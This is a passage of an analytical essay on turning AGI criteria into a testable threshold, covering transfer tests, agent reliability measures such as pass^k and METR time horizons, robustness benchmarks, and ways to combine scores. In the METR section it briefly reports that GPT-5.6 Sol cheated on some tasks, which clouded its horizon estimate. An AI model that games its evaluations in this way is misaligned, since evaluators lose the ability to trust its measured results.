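*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) has a useful design for the more usual case. For each of its 100 advanced tasks, the agent either starts without practice or first completes two related basic tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives every system the same tasks in the same order, so that none benefits from a more favourable order. A test of transfer could combine these features with the unrelated cards from Qin and colleagues' experiment. One copy of the system would practise related tasks, another would spend the same time on unrelated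 ones, and a third would get no practice. The copy with unrelated practice would show how much of the improvement comes from getting used to the test, and the copy with no practice would show whether practice made performance worse.

The criterion could then read:

> The test uses tasks that were released after the system's training ended and that the system does poorly without practice. The system practises on some tasks and is then tested on others, and the testers state in advance how the two sets differ. To pass, it must do better on the final tasks than identical copies given unrelated practice or none, or match their results with less effort. The average improvement must reach a stated size, no more than a stated share of the final tasks may get worse, and scores on the practice tasks may later fall by no more than a stated amount.

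## Reliability when the environment changes

An agent that has learned to file court papers might still get one filing in ten wrong, or fail completely when the court redesigns its website. *Reliability* is success that recurs over repeated attempts and survives changes in conditions. Suppose the law firm's agent also enters invoices in the firm's accounting software. The firm needs three things from it:

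- *Repetition*: while the software stays the same, the agent should enter the same kind of invoice correctly every time.
- *Stability*: if an update moves the "Submit" button to the top of the page and renames the "Case number" field "Matter reference", the correct result is still the same, and the agent should still produce it.
- *Adaptation*: if the firm decides that a partner must approve every invoice over £500, the old procedure gives the wrong result, and the agent has to change it.

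An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another. An agent that repeats exactly the same steps every day will do well on repetition but break the approval rule every time. If it is too quick to treat a change as important, it might stop work to ask what "matter" means.

A change to the environment can require different steps even when the correct result stays the same. If a field is renamed, for example, a person would hardly notice, but an agent that sends data directly to the software under the old name will get an error.

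### Eight successes in a row

The usual measure of repetition comes from a customer-service benchmark by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*. An agent talks to a simulated customer and changes orders or flight bookings in a database, and software checks whether the database ends up as it should. The measure, pass^k, is the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one does. If an agent attempts each task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

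pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at one task, and k is 2. There are 28 possible pairs of attempts. Both succeed in 15 of them, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Both fail in only one, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

Pass@k is the right measure for a programmer who can test every answer and keep the one that works, but the law firm needs pass^k because it has to pay each invoice correctly on the first attempt.

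If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its failures are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is above 99.99%.

Real failures are often not independent, because an agent finds some tasks easy and can't do others at all. The same 90% average can then produce very different results:

| How the 90% average arises | pass^8 | pass@8 |
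|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 43% | Over 99.99% |
| It always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest | 58% | Over 99.99% |
| It always succeeds on nine-tenths of the tasks and never on the rest | 90% | 90% |

Pass^8 is the chance that an agent succeeds on all eight of eight attempts at a task. If attempts at the same task are independent, an agent with an average success rate of 90% has a pass^8 of at least 43%. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks in τ-bench. Its pass^8 was about 25%, but would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard.

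GPT-5 shows the same pattern on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed ones, its average is 50% and its pass^8 is about 33%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, pass^8 would be about 0.4%.

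Retrying doesn't help with a task the agent always fails, but the firm can identify such tasks and give them to a person. It can't do this if the agent fails at random, a tenth of the time, on every task.

Failures can also share a cause and so happen together. If an update breaks the agent's method of entering invoices, every invoice that day may go wrong, even after months without a mistake. A pass^8 score measured before the update does not reflect this risk.

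### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a research nonprofit that measures how much AI agents can do without help, expresses an agent's ability as a length of task. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve to their results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

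Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the *50% time horizon* (the task length at which the agent's success rate is 50%), and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With an h of 8 hours, the 80% horizon is 2 hours if β is 1 and 30 minutes if β is 0.5.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The bracketed ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

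| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so which model suits a buyer better may depend on how often the model has to succeed. The intervals overlap too much for either ranking to be certain.

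METR warns that measurements above 16 hours, including the one for Mythos Preview, are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. Cheating makes measurements of long horizons even less reliable. Metavert reports that METR got three estimates of the 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol: about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three robust.

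The 80% horizon also depends heavily on a few failures at easy tasks. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The fitted curve became steeper, so the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The law firm would probably want a success rate of at least 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more short tasks and the result would be very sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method. For example, extending the original curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 19 seconds, while extending the curve with the changed results gives roughly 4 minutes, and neither figure is a sensible estimate of what the model can do.

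Even an accurate 80% horizon wouldn't measure how consistently an agent succeeds at the same task. An agent that always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest could have the same horizon as one that succeeds on every task four times out of five. METR's horizons are averages, so a buyer who needs eight successes in a row has to look at the results of repeated attempts separately.

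### Twelve measures of reliability

The broadest study of repeated attempts is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The Princeton researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 questions from the GAIA test for AI assistants and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because of errors such as wrong answer keys. Each model attempted every task five times.

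The study behind Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores the consistency of an agent's results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. But five failures also score 1. In the tracker, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has a consistency of 0.80, while the most accurate succeeds 80.0% of the time and has a consistency of 0.85. The measure helps diagnose an agent, but a test for AGI should use pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, because consistent failure doesn't raise it.

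The study combines most of its twelve measures into an overall score for consistency, robustness (how well the agent copes with faults and changes) and predictability (how well its confidence matches its results). It reports safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. On the airline tasks, the most common safety failure was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. The tracker's overall scores run from 0.69 to 0.87, a much narrower range than that of the accuracy figures.

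Part of this contrast comes from the scales, since a reliability score of 0.69 can rise by at most 0.31. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the failure rate falls by 76%, from 83.3% to 20.0%, while the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. Reliability still improves less, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

The results are worse on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate there than earlier models from the same companies but no more reliable.

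An early version of the study made agents look less consistent than they were. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about that version, gives consistency scores of 30% to 75%. The formula they used at the time gave a task zero unless all five results were the same. They have since corrected the formula and added newer models, and the scores on the tracker now range from 0.55 to 0.87.

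Whether agents' reliability has risen as fast as their average success depends on how one measures reliability. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 50% and 80% of the time, have grown at very similar rates. The Princeton study finds slower progress in agents' ability to repeat their successes and detect their own failures.

Reliability might still catch up. Rabanser and colleagues admit that extending the current trend in a straight line would bring perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. For high-stakes work without supervision, they want success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%. If failures are independent, an agent that enters each invoice correctly 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of entering 1,000 invoices without a mistake,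 compared with 99% for an agent with a 99.999% success rate.

### Faults, pop-ups and renamed fields

Most models in the Princeton study coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that times out, and with format changes, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". Rewording the request caused more trouble, which is surprising because a person would understand "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" equally easily.

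The fault test may have been too easy. The researchers gave each call to a tool a 20% chance of a fault. But in the pseudocode they publish, the software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, before the agent sees any error. The chance that a fault reaches the agent is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.02

If the experiment followed the pseudocode, about 98% of calls went through normally, so the high scores are weak evidence of how well agents handle faults. Rabanser and colleagues also say that their tests don't yet cover larger changes, such as a new version of a tool or a reorganized database.

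Agents do much worse when the interface doesn't work as expected. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agent frameworks on 207 web and phone tasks with 42 kinds of interference, including pop-ups that cover a button, pages that load slowly and labels that contradict each other. Each agent attempted each task three times under normal conditions and three times with interference, with the same instructions and correct result. Every agent did worse with interference, losing between 13.8% and 78.6% of its original score. An agent that completed 60% of the tasks under normal conditions would complete about 52% with the smallest loss and about 13% with the largest.

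Six of the seven frameworks ran on GPT-5.5, so much of that spread probably comes from the harness and the type of device rather than the model. The test may understate the losses because it counts a task as done if any of the three attempts succeeds (pass@3). The losses might be larger under pass^3, which requires all three to succeed. The test may also overstate the losses because it allows only ten steps per attempt, and an agent that spends two of them closing pop-ups could run out of steps on a task it can do.

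An interruption can also make a task impossible, and the agent shouldn't lose marks for that. *ENVS* (2026) describes a version of the OSWorld computer tasks in which a simulated second user opens windows and triggers notifications while the agent works. The second user can't type into the agent's windows or touch files that affect the score, and the agent can undo every interruption in a few actions.

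Renamed fields may be one of the easier problems to fix. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) renames the fields of tools, leaves the old names in the examples and adds irrelevant tools. On one set of tasks, an automatic check of the agent's call against the tool's current description could detect 20 of the 22 failures that these changes caused with the main model. On another set, it could detect all 45. A harness could then prompt the model to correct the call, without retraining.

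Automatic checks can't catch a wrong value that has the right form. An agent that sends "Case number" to software that requires "Matter reference" gets an error, but if the software starts to report amounts in pence instead of pounds, every call still works. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. A high score on a test of timeouts and error messages therefore doesn't show that an agent would notice the change to pence.

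### When the tools or rules really change

Agents often reach their tools through MCP servers, programs that offer tools in a standard format. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) alters the tools on 123 real servers in 11 ways, based on how such servers have changed in practice. Of the 12 models tested, even strong ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did significantly worse after the changes.

In one example, an agent had to find trains between two cities. It originally searched by city and found every train. Then it received a new tool description with an instruction to look up station codes first. The agent followed the instruction but searched between only one station in each city, so it missed other trains the user wanted.

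A single change often affects several tools. If an airline adds a new class of ticket, the booking, refund and seat-selection tools all have to handle it. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, represent the data, the tools and their connections as a graph, so that a tester can make one change and the software updates everything that depends on it. Without these updates, an agent might fail because the test environment is inconsistent. A change can also be an improvement, such as a new tool, and an agent that ignores it might still get the right answer but waste time. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents work efficiently as the available tools evolve.

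Memory could make adaptation harder. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) points out that nobody has tested how agents adapt to a changed tool when their memory still describes the old one. The renamed tables in Asawa and colleagues' database series come close to such a test, and GPT-5.4's earlier experience hardly helped it there. An agent with a stored procedure for invoices might do even worse than one without, because it would follow the procedure without looking at the new form.

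The £500 rule is harder still, because the accounting software may keep accepting invoices that no partner has approved. The agent would get no error or strange result. It would have to read the announcement, connect it with the invoices and remember it the next day.

τ-bench would be a good basis for testing this. Each agent gets a written policy, and the software enforces only some of it. The airline policy, for instance, sets a free baggage allowance for each type of customer, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. A tester could change the allowance between two sessions and see whether the agent charges the new amount. The tester should also reword part of the policy without changing its meaning, to catch agents that react to any edit.

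### People make mistakes too

Chen and colleagues are right that a test for AGI shouldn't demand perfect reliability, which no person has. Comparing the system's reliability with a person's still matters, because the firm's alternative is to give the invoices to a clerk.

Little data exists for this comparison. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. At those rates, a person has a 92% to 96% chance of eight successes in a row, compared with 43% for the agent that succeeds 90% of the time. METR used the failure rates only as a rough guide, and entering an invoice may be harder than the tasks in that research.

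Rabanser and colleagues note that people typically answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly. But this is an average over people, so it doesn't show how often the same person would get the same question right five times.

People vary more in speed. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its human experts took between a third and three times the typical time for the task, so it would be unfair to fail an agent just because its running time varies. METR's horizons don't compare the success rates of agents and people, because METR calculates the length of a task mainly from the people who completed it, so human failures hardly affect the result.

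Whether a worker corrects mistakes may matter more than how often they make them, so someone who makes more mistakes but fixes them can be more reliable than someone who makes fewer. Suppose a job has 20 steps and each goes right 95% of the time. If nobody corrects any mistakes, the whole job succeeds only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the worker notices and repairs half of them, this rises to 60%, and if they repair nine out of ten, it rises to 90%.

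Current agents are weak at this kind of checking, and those in *OSWorld 2.0* did little to correct their mistakes. The Princeton researchers asked each agent, after every task, how confident it was in its answer. They then calculated how often an agent was more confident about a task it had got right than about one it had got wrong, where guessing would give 50%. The agents on Princeton's tracker scored between 54% and 75%, and the agent that got the most tasks right scored only 54%. Such an agent might correctly estimate that it gets four invoices in five right but be little better than chance at identifying the wrong ones, so the firm would have to check them all.

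Offices also catch mistakes by having a second person check the work. This works less well with two copies of the same model, because they are likely to fail at the same tasks. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of METR's two-hour tasks, so a second copy would probably have failed at them too. A different model or a person would be a better checker.

Rabanser and colleagues also discuss the objection that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway. This is true of an agent with 100% accuracy, but one with 90% accuracy might fail at the same tenth of its tasks every time or at a different tenth each time, and its accuracy would be the same in both cases.

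### A criterion for reliability

A test needs many attempts to show that an agent is highly reliable. An agent with a true success rate of only 69% still has about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times out of eight. To rule out a rate below 99% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row. Few groups could run 300 attempts at a task that takes hours, so a threshold of 99% or more is practical only for short tasks or for a large set of similar tasks.

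The tester should base the required success rate on how often people succeed when they do the same tasks repeatedly, with their usual opportunities to check their work. The agent should be free to take a different route each time, because the order of the clicks doesn't matter to the firm as long as the invoice is right.

When a tool or rule changes, the agent needs some way to find out, such as an announcement or an error message. The tester should let it keep its memory and skills from before the change, since a fresh copy would have no old habits to overcome. If the correct response is to stop and ask, the tester should count that as a success. An agent that asks about every invoice should still fail, because most invoices need no approval.

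The criterion could then read:

> The test specifies the tasks, the number of attempts at each, and the limits below. The system must succeed on every attempt at a minimum share of the tasks. That share may fall by no more than a fixed amount when testers reword requests, rearrange or rename parts of the interface, or cause temporary faults that the system has to handle itself. When testers change a tool or a rule in a way the system can discover, it must meet the new requirements within a fixed number of attempts and keep meeting them, without changing its results on unaffected tasks. Throughout the test, errors that the system neither repairs nor reports must stay below a fixed rate, with a separate and stricter limit for errors that cause serious harm.

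## Turning the criteria into a threshold

The four criteria still leave some values unspecified, such as "a stated share" of tasks or "a fixed amount" of decline. Until someone sets these values, two testers could apply the same criterion to the same agent and reach opposite verdicts. Testers also need a rule for an agent that meets only three of the four criteria.

### What a threshold has to specify

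A threshold needs specific tasks, because an agent might do well at office work and badly at planning holidays. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means "there will never be a single test". He may be right, but a threshold can combine several tests, as a school-leaving exam does.

The verdict also depends on which people the tester compares the agent with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the law firm's agent files 92% of court papers correctly. An adult who has never seen the court's website might manage 40%, a new clerk with a week's training 90%, and a clerk with ten years' experience 99%. The agent does better than the first two people but worse than the experienced clerk.

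Another question is which tools a system may use during a test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because companies often don't reveal how the parts fit together and a result for the model alone wouldn't show how the product performs. But tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. Burnell and colleagues want testers to decide case by case which tools to allow, and at the very least to give the people in the comparison the same ones.

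Without a cost limit, a developer can raise a score by spending more. Lassiter and Bent report that agents differ in how much text they process and in their harnesses, and that existing evaluations don't account for these differences. The limit should cover failed attempts too. Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at *OSWorld 2.0* tasks cost about $72 each, but it completed 20.6% of the tasks, so each completed task cost about $350. Time can matter as much as money. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per *OSWorld 2.0* task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, so a one-hour limit would probably lower Sol's score more.

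The pass mark needs a margin of error. If an agent's true success rate is 80% and the test has 100 tasks, its score will usually fall between 72% and 88%. With 400 tasks, the range narrows to between 76% and 84%. A careful tester would therefore have three verdicts: pass, fail, and too close to call.

### Averages and minimums

Suppose an agent scores 0.95 on persistent state, 0.95 on learned skill, 0.95 on transfer and 0.15 on reliability. Its average is a respectable-sounding 0.75, but its minimum is 0.15.

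For the law firm, the minimum is the better guide, because the agent's excellent memory can't make up for its failure to do the work consistently. If a job succeeds only when all four things go right, and they are independent, the agent's chance of success is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.15, or about 13%.

A minimum also throws information away. If the agent's other three scores had been 0.5, its minimum would still have been 0.15. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, considers a pure minimum impractical for this reason, because it moves only when the weakest score does. The paper instead uses a family of averages

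M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

in which the weak scores count for more as p gets smaller. The four scores above give:

| Rule | Value of p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean | 0 (as a limit) | 0.60 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.41 |
| Minimum | −∞ (as a limit) | 0.15 |

Fourati's own measure averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% by this measure on the ten-part test by Hendrycks and colleagues, compared with 58% by the ordinary average (one point above the official total) and 16% by the geometric mean. GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with 27% by the ordinary average.

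These lower figures are less precise than they look. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, and a geometric mean with a zero in it is always zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing the zero with one millionth, which gives the 16%, but one hundredth would give about 39%. Nobody has measured GPT-5's memory finely enough to choose between the two. As support, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But the two tests have different scales, so similar percentages could easily be a coincidence.

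A threshold can avoid the problem by setting a separate pass mark for each criterion and requiring the system to reach them all. This kind of minimum rule suits the four criteria because they have different units. Transfer is an improvement in points, while reliability is a share of tasks, so averaging the two would not give a meaningful score.

Requiring a system to pass every test means that good systems will fail by chance more often. If a system has a 95% chance of passing each of four tests, and the results are independent, it has only an 81% chance of passing them all. A retest with new tasks would help, but the tester has to fix the number of retests beforehand, or a weak system could keep trying until it passed by chance.

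A system's strengths may still offset its weaknesses within a single criterion. In the test of persistent state, for example, excellent notes can make up for a poor memory.

### How existing proposals decide

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten domains 10 points and define AGI as a score of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. In August 2026 the project's web page listed only those two models, although several stronger ones had come out since.

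Averaging hides no weaknesses at 100 points, because a system can only reach 100 by getting full marks everywhere. Lower totals, which are the ones people quote, can hide missing abilities, so a score of 57 doesn't mean a system is 57% of the way to AGI. Memory storage is worth 10 points, but planning and adaptation are worth 1 point each, so a system that could neither plan nor work out an unstated rule from feedback could still score 98.

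The paper describes many kinds of task and gives examples, but the test isn't a fixed dataset, and testers may use the best evaluations available at the time. This keeps the test from going out of date, but it also means that two testers could give the same model different totals.

Google DeepMind's 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework grades how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. Burnell and colleagues build on it with a framework that lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

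For each faculty, testers would give a system private tasks that an independent body has checked. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks. The result is a profile showing what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles:

- A system below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work.
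- A system above the median in all ten will probably do well in many settings.
- A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though even this would need further scrutiny.

Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile would count as AGI, so their framework is more a way to measure systems than a threshold. They also find large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so no one can fill in a whole profile yet.

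At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply to the *Nature* article, made a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on ten substantially different tasks. According to the AGI Society, they specified that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Marcus and Brundage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Tasks in ten domains | Private tasks for ten faculties | Ten specified tasks |
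| Pass mark | 100 points | None | Eight tasks |
| Can strength offset weakness? | Yes, in any total below 100 | No, because there is no total | Any two tasks may fail |

The eight-out-of-ten rule is a sensible compromise. Doing very well on one task can't make up for failing another, but a system can still pass after a little bad luck. A system with an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each task would succeed at eight or more 93% of the time, but at all ten only 35% of the time. The rule's weakness is that a system can fail any two tasks and still pass, so it works best when no single task is essential.

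In a post reproduced in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks on his list, and that he would like to see Astra try. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports his estimate, in an article of 6 September, that Astra might meet one or two. That was a guess about a new model by a well-known sceptic, so it can't replace running the tasks.

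### Which tests Astra has taken

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society published a table that lists proposed tests of general intelligence alongside Astra's results. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Others include the Wozniak Coffee Test, the Nilsson Employment Test and recent benchmarks such as GAIA.

Astra scores well on many recent benchmarks, but the society notes that nobody had directly evaluated it on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The table relies on evidence from earlier GPT models even for the imitation game, and also for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes if it creates something that its designers can't explain from its design.

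According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the society sorts its evidence into direct tests of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. Only direct tests can show that Astra itself passes. The society concludes that the published evidence doesn't yet support the claim that Astra is AGI. Diario TI points out that Astra may still have the abilities for which the society found no test.

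It is easy to credit a model with another model's work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra helped formalize and verify it. A list of everything OpenAI's systems can do would therefore overstate what Astra has shown.

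Missing scores also make averages unreliable. Suppose a system scores 0.95 on two of the four criteria and is untested on the others. Its average could be anything from 0.475 to 0.975. A company that averaged only the two known scores would report 0.95, and it would have an incentive never to run the other tests.

### Does mathematics rule out a threshold?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that claims of AGI have no definite meaning unless they specify four things: a family of tasks, how often each task comes up (the *distribution*), how to score performance, and a budget. The paper then defines AGI by a list of axioms. The axiom of breadth is

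P(score on a randomly drawn task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

With θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the system must score at least 0.8 on at least 90% of the tasks it draws. The other core axioms are:

- **Adaptivity**: after a limited amount of practice within a task, the system reaches a required score on most tasks.
- **Transfer**: practice on earlier tasks raises its average score on new ones by a required amount.
- **Composition**: if it can do two tasks separately, it can usually do them combined, without an explosion in the resources it needs.
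- **Robustness**: for every permitted change to the tasks, its score on most of them falls by no more than a small amount.

Majumdar also requires autonomy, a benefit from tools, accurate confidence and respect for constraints. The tool axiom requires an agent to do better on average with tools than without them, which brings back part of the component definition. Oddly, an agent that already did every task perfectly without tools would fail this axiom. A system with no room to improve would similarly fail the transfer axiom.

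Several of the paper's results are about what a test can't establish. The simplest is that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks but not under another. An agent that can only do court filing looks very capable at a firm where filing is 95% of the work, but useless at one where it is 5%. This is a good reason to publish the mix of tasks as part of the threshold.

A related result supports the minimum rule. Suppose we want an agent's average score to be high no matter how often each task comes up. All the work might be of the kind the agent does worst, so the highest average we can guarantee is its lowest score on any task. A buyer who doesn't know what next year's work will be should therefore care a lot about the minimum. No agent could meet this standard for every conceivable task, but some agent might meet it for a limited list.

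Other conclusions in the paper are stronger than its proofs. Majumdar claims that an arbitrarily small shift in the distribution can make an agent fail the breadth axiom if there is at least one task it can't do. The proof needs a shift bigger than δ, the failure rate that the axiom allows. Suppose a threshold requires success on 90% of tasks and an agent succeeds on 98%. If 1% of the work changes to tasks it can't do, it still succeeds on at least 97%, and it can't fall below 90% until more than 8% of the work has changed. An agent exactly at the threshold can fail after a tiny shift, so a tester should want some margin above it.

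The "impossibility of universal robustness" has a similar gap. According to the theorem, an agent fails the robustness axiom if a permitted change lowers its score too much, however rarely. But the last step of the proof works only if the allowed failure rate is zero. If rewording requests makes an agent fail 3% of tasks, it still passes a threshold that allows 5%.

Majumdar also gives a limit on how far an agent's average score on its practice tasks can differ, in expectation, from its average on new tasks drawn from the same distribution:

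expected difference ≤ √(2I / n)

Here n is the number of practice tasks and I measures how much information about those tasks the trained agent contains. If n is 100 and I is 2, the expected difference is at most 0.2. A small I means that the two averages must be close, which contradicts Majumdar's conclusion that practice scores are poor evidence of transfer when I is small. In any case, a tester can avoid relying on practice scores by scoring the agent on tasks it didn't practise.

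The paper applies Rice's theorem, a classic result about what computers can't decide. The theorem implies that no program could read the code of every possible agent and always determine correctly whether the agent meets the definition. Majumdar adds that an agent can't contain such a program, so it can't certify itself or its successors this way.

Testing is still possible. A driving examiner can't deduce from a candidate's brain how she will drive on every road, but can watch her drive on some roads and accept a small risk of being wrong. An AI system could test its successor in the same way. If a threshold uses a finite list of tasks with a time limit for each, Rice's theorem is not an obstacle, because a tester can run the agent on every task.

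Majumdar argues that no finite set of observations is enough to reach the right verdict for every possible distribution. Fixing one distribution in advance makes the problem easier, but a tester still can't reliably distinguish a system just above the threshold from one just below it from a finite sample.

### An illustrative threshold

The following threshold shows what the four criteria might look like with the blanks filled in. The numbers are invented, and a real test would need to base them on people's results.

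The tasks are computer-based office work from ten occupations, using software and rules that appeared after the system's training ended. The comparison group is adults with a secondary education who are new to the work and get the same manuals, software and practice as the system. The system may use any memory or tools that ordinary customers can buy, but nothing built for the test. Its cost per correctly completed task, including failed attempts, must be no more than the cost of paying a person to do the task. The system must pass all four parts, with one retest on new tasks.

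| Criterion | Illustrative pass mark | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent state | Over three months, the right result on 90% of tasks that depend on earlier facts, separately for unchanged facts, openly changed facts and facts that changed by implication | No known result. In the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, its notes had to last for only one game |
| Learned skill | After ten practice jobs, success on new instances 20 points higher than with everything it learned removed, and the learning pays for itself within 20 uses | No known result. It wrote useful programs in ARC-AGI-3, but for a single game at a time |
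| Transfer | On unfamiliar tasks, an average 10 points above copies with unrelated practice or none. At most a tenth of the tasks get worse, and scores on the practice tasks fall by at most 5 points | No known result with such copies. It scored 62.7% or 99.9% on unfamiliar games, depending on the harness |
| Reliability | Eight successes in eight attempts on 80% of tasks, and at most 5 points less after cosmetic changes. New rules followed within two attempts. Unrepaired and unreported errors in under 1% of attempts, and serious ones in under 0.1% | No known result for repeated attempts. It earned 72.6% on the offline part of *OSWorld 2.0*, which gives partial credit |

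The verdict on Astra should therefore be "not shown", because its known scores can't substitute for the missing ones. OpenAI or someone else may have run tests like these without publishing the results, and Astra might pass some of the four parts easily.

The consultancy Forrester applied a looser standard and reached a different answer, announcing in an article title that AGI "has arrived" but is "just barely competent". According to Diario TI, Forrester's analysts relied on learning, collaboration and building tools, but conceded that the learning they saw was confined to one session and that collaboration was still unreliable. Learning that ends with the session wouldn't meet the test of persistent state.

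The reliability test would be expensive. The system makes eight attempts at each of 400 tasks, or 3,200 in total. If it makes no serious error in any of them, and the attempts are independent, the tester can be about 95% confident that the system's rate of serious errors is below 0.1%. At $72 an attempt, which is what Opus 4.8 cost on *OSWorld 2.0*, the test would cost about $230,000. A large AI company could easily pay that, but few universities could afford it for every new model.

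None of the four criteria requires breadth, so it has to come from the ten occupations. The tester could apply the pass marks to each occupation separately, so that a system couldn't make up for very poor accounting with excellent scheduling. But each occupation would then have only 40 tasks, and a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The tester would have to pay for more tasks or accept more verdicts of "too close to call".

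A pass would also show ability only in office work. Someone who thinks AGI must include physical skill, or the full range of social understanding in Burnell and colleagues' list, would need to add tests for those.

### Would most people fail?

One objection to strict thresholds is that they exclude people, whom everyone regards as generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues raised it against demands for perfection, but it can also apply to a test that sounds much more modest.

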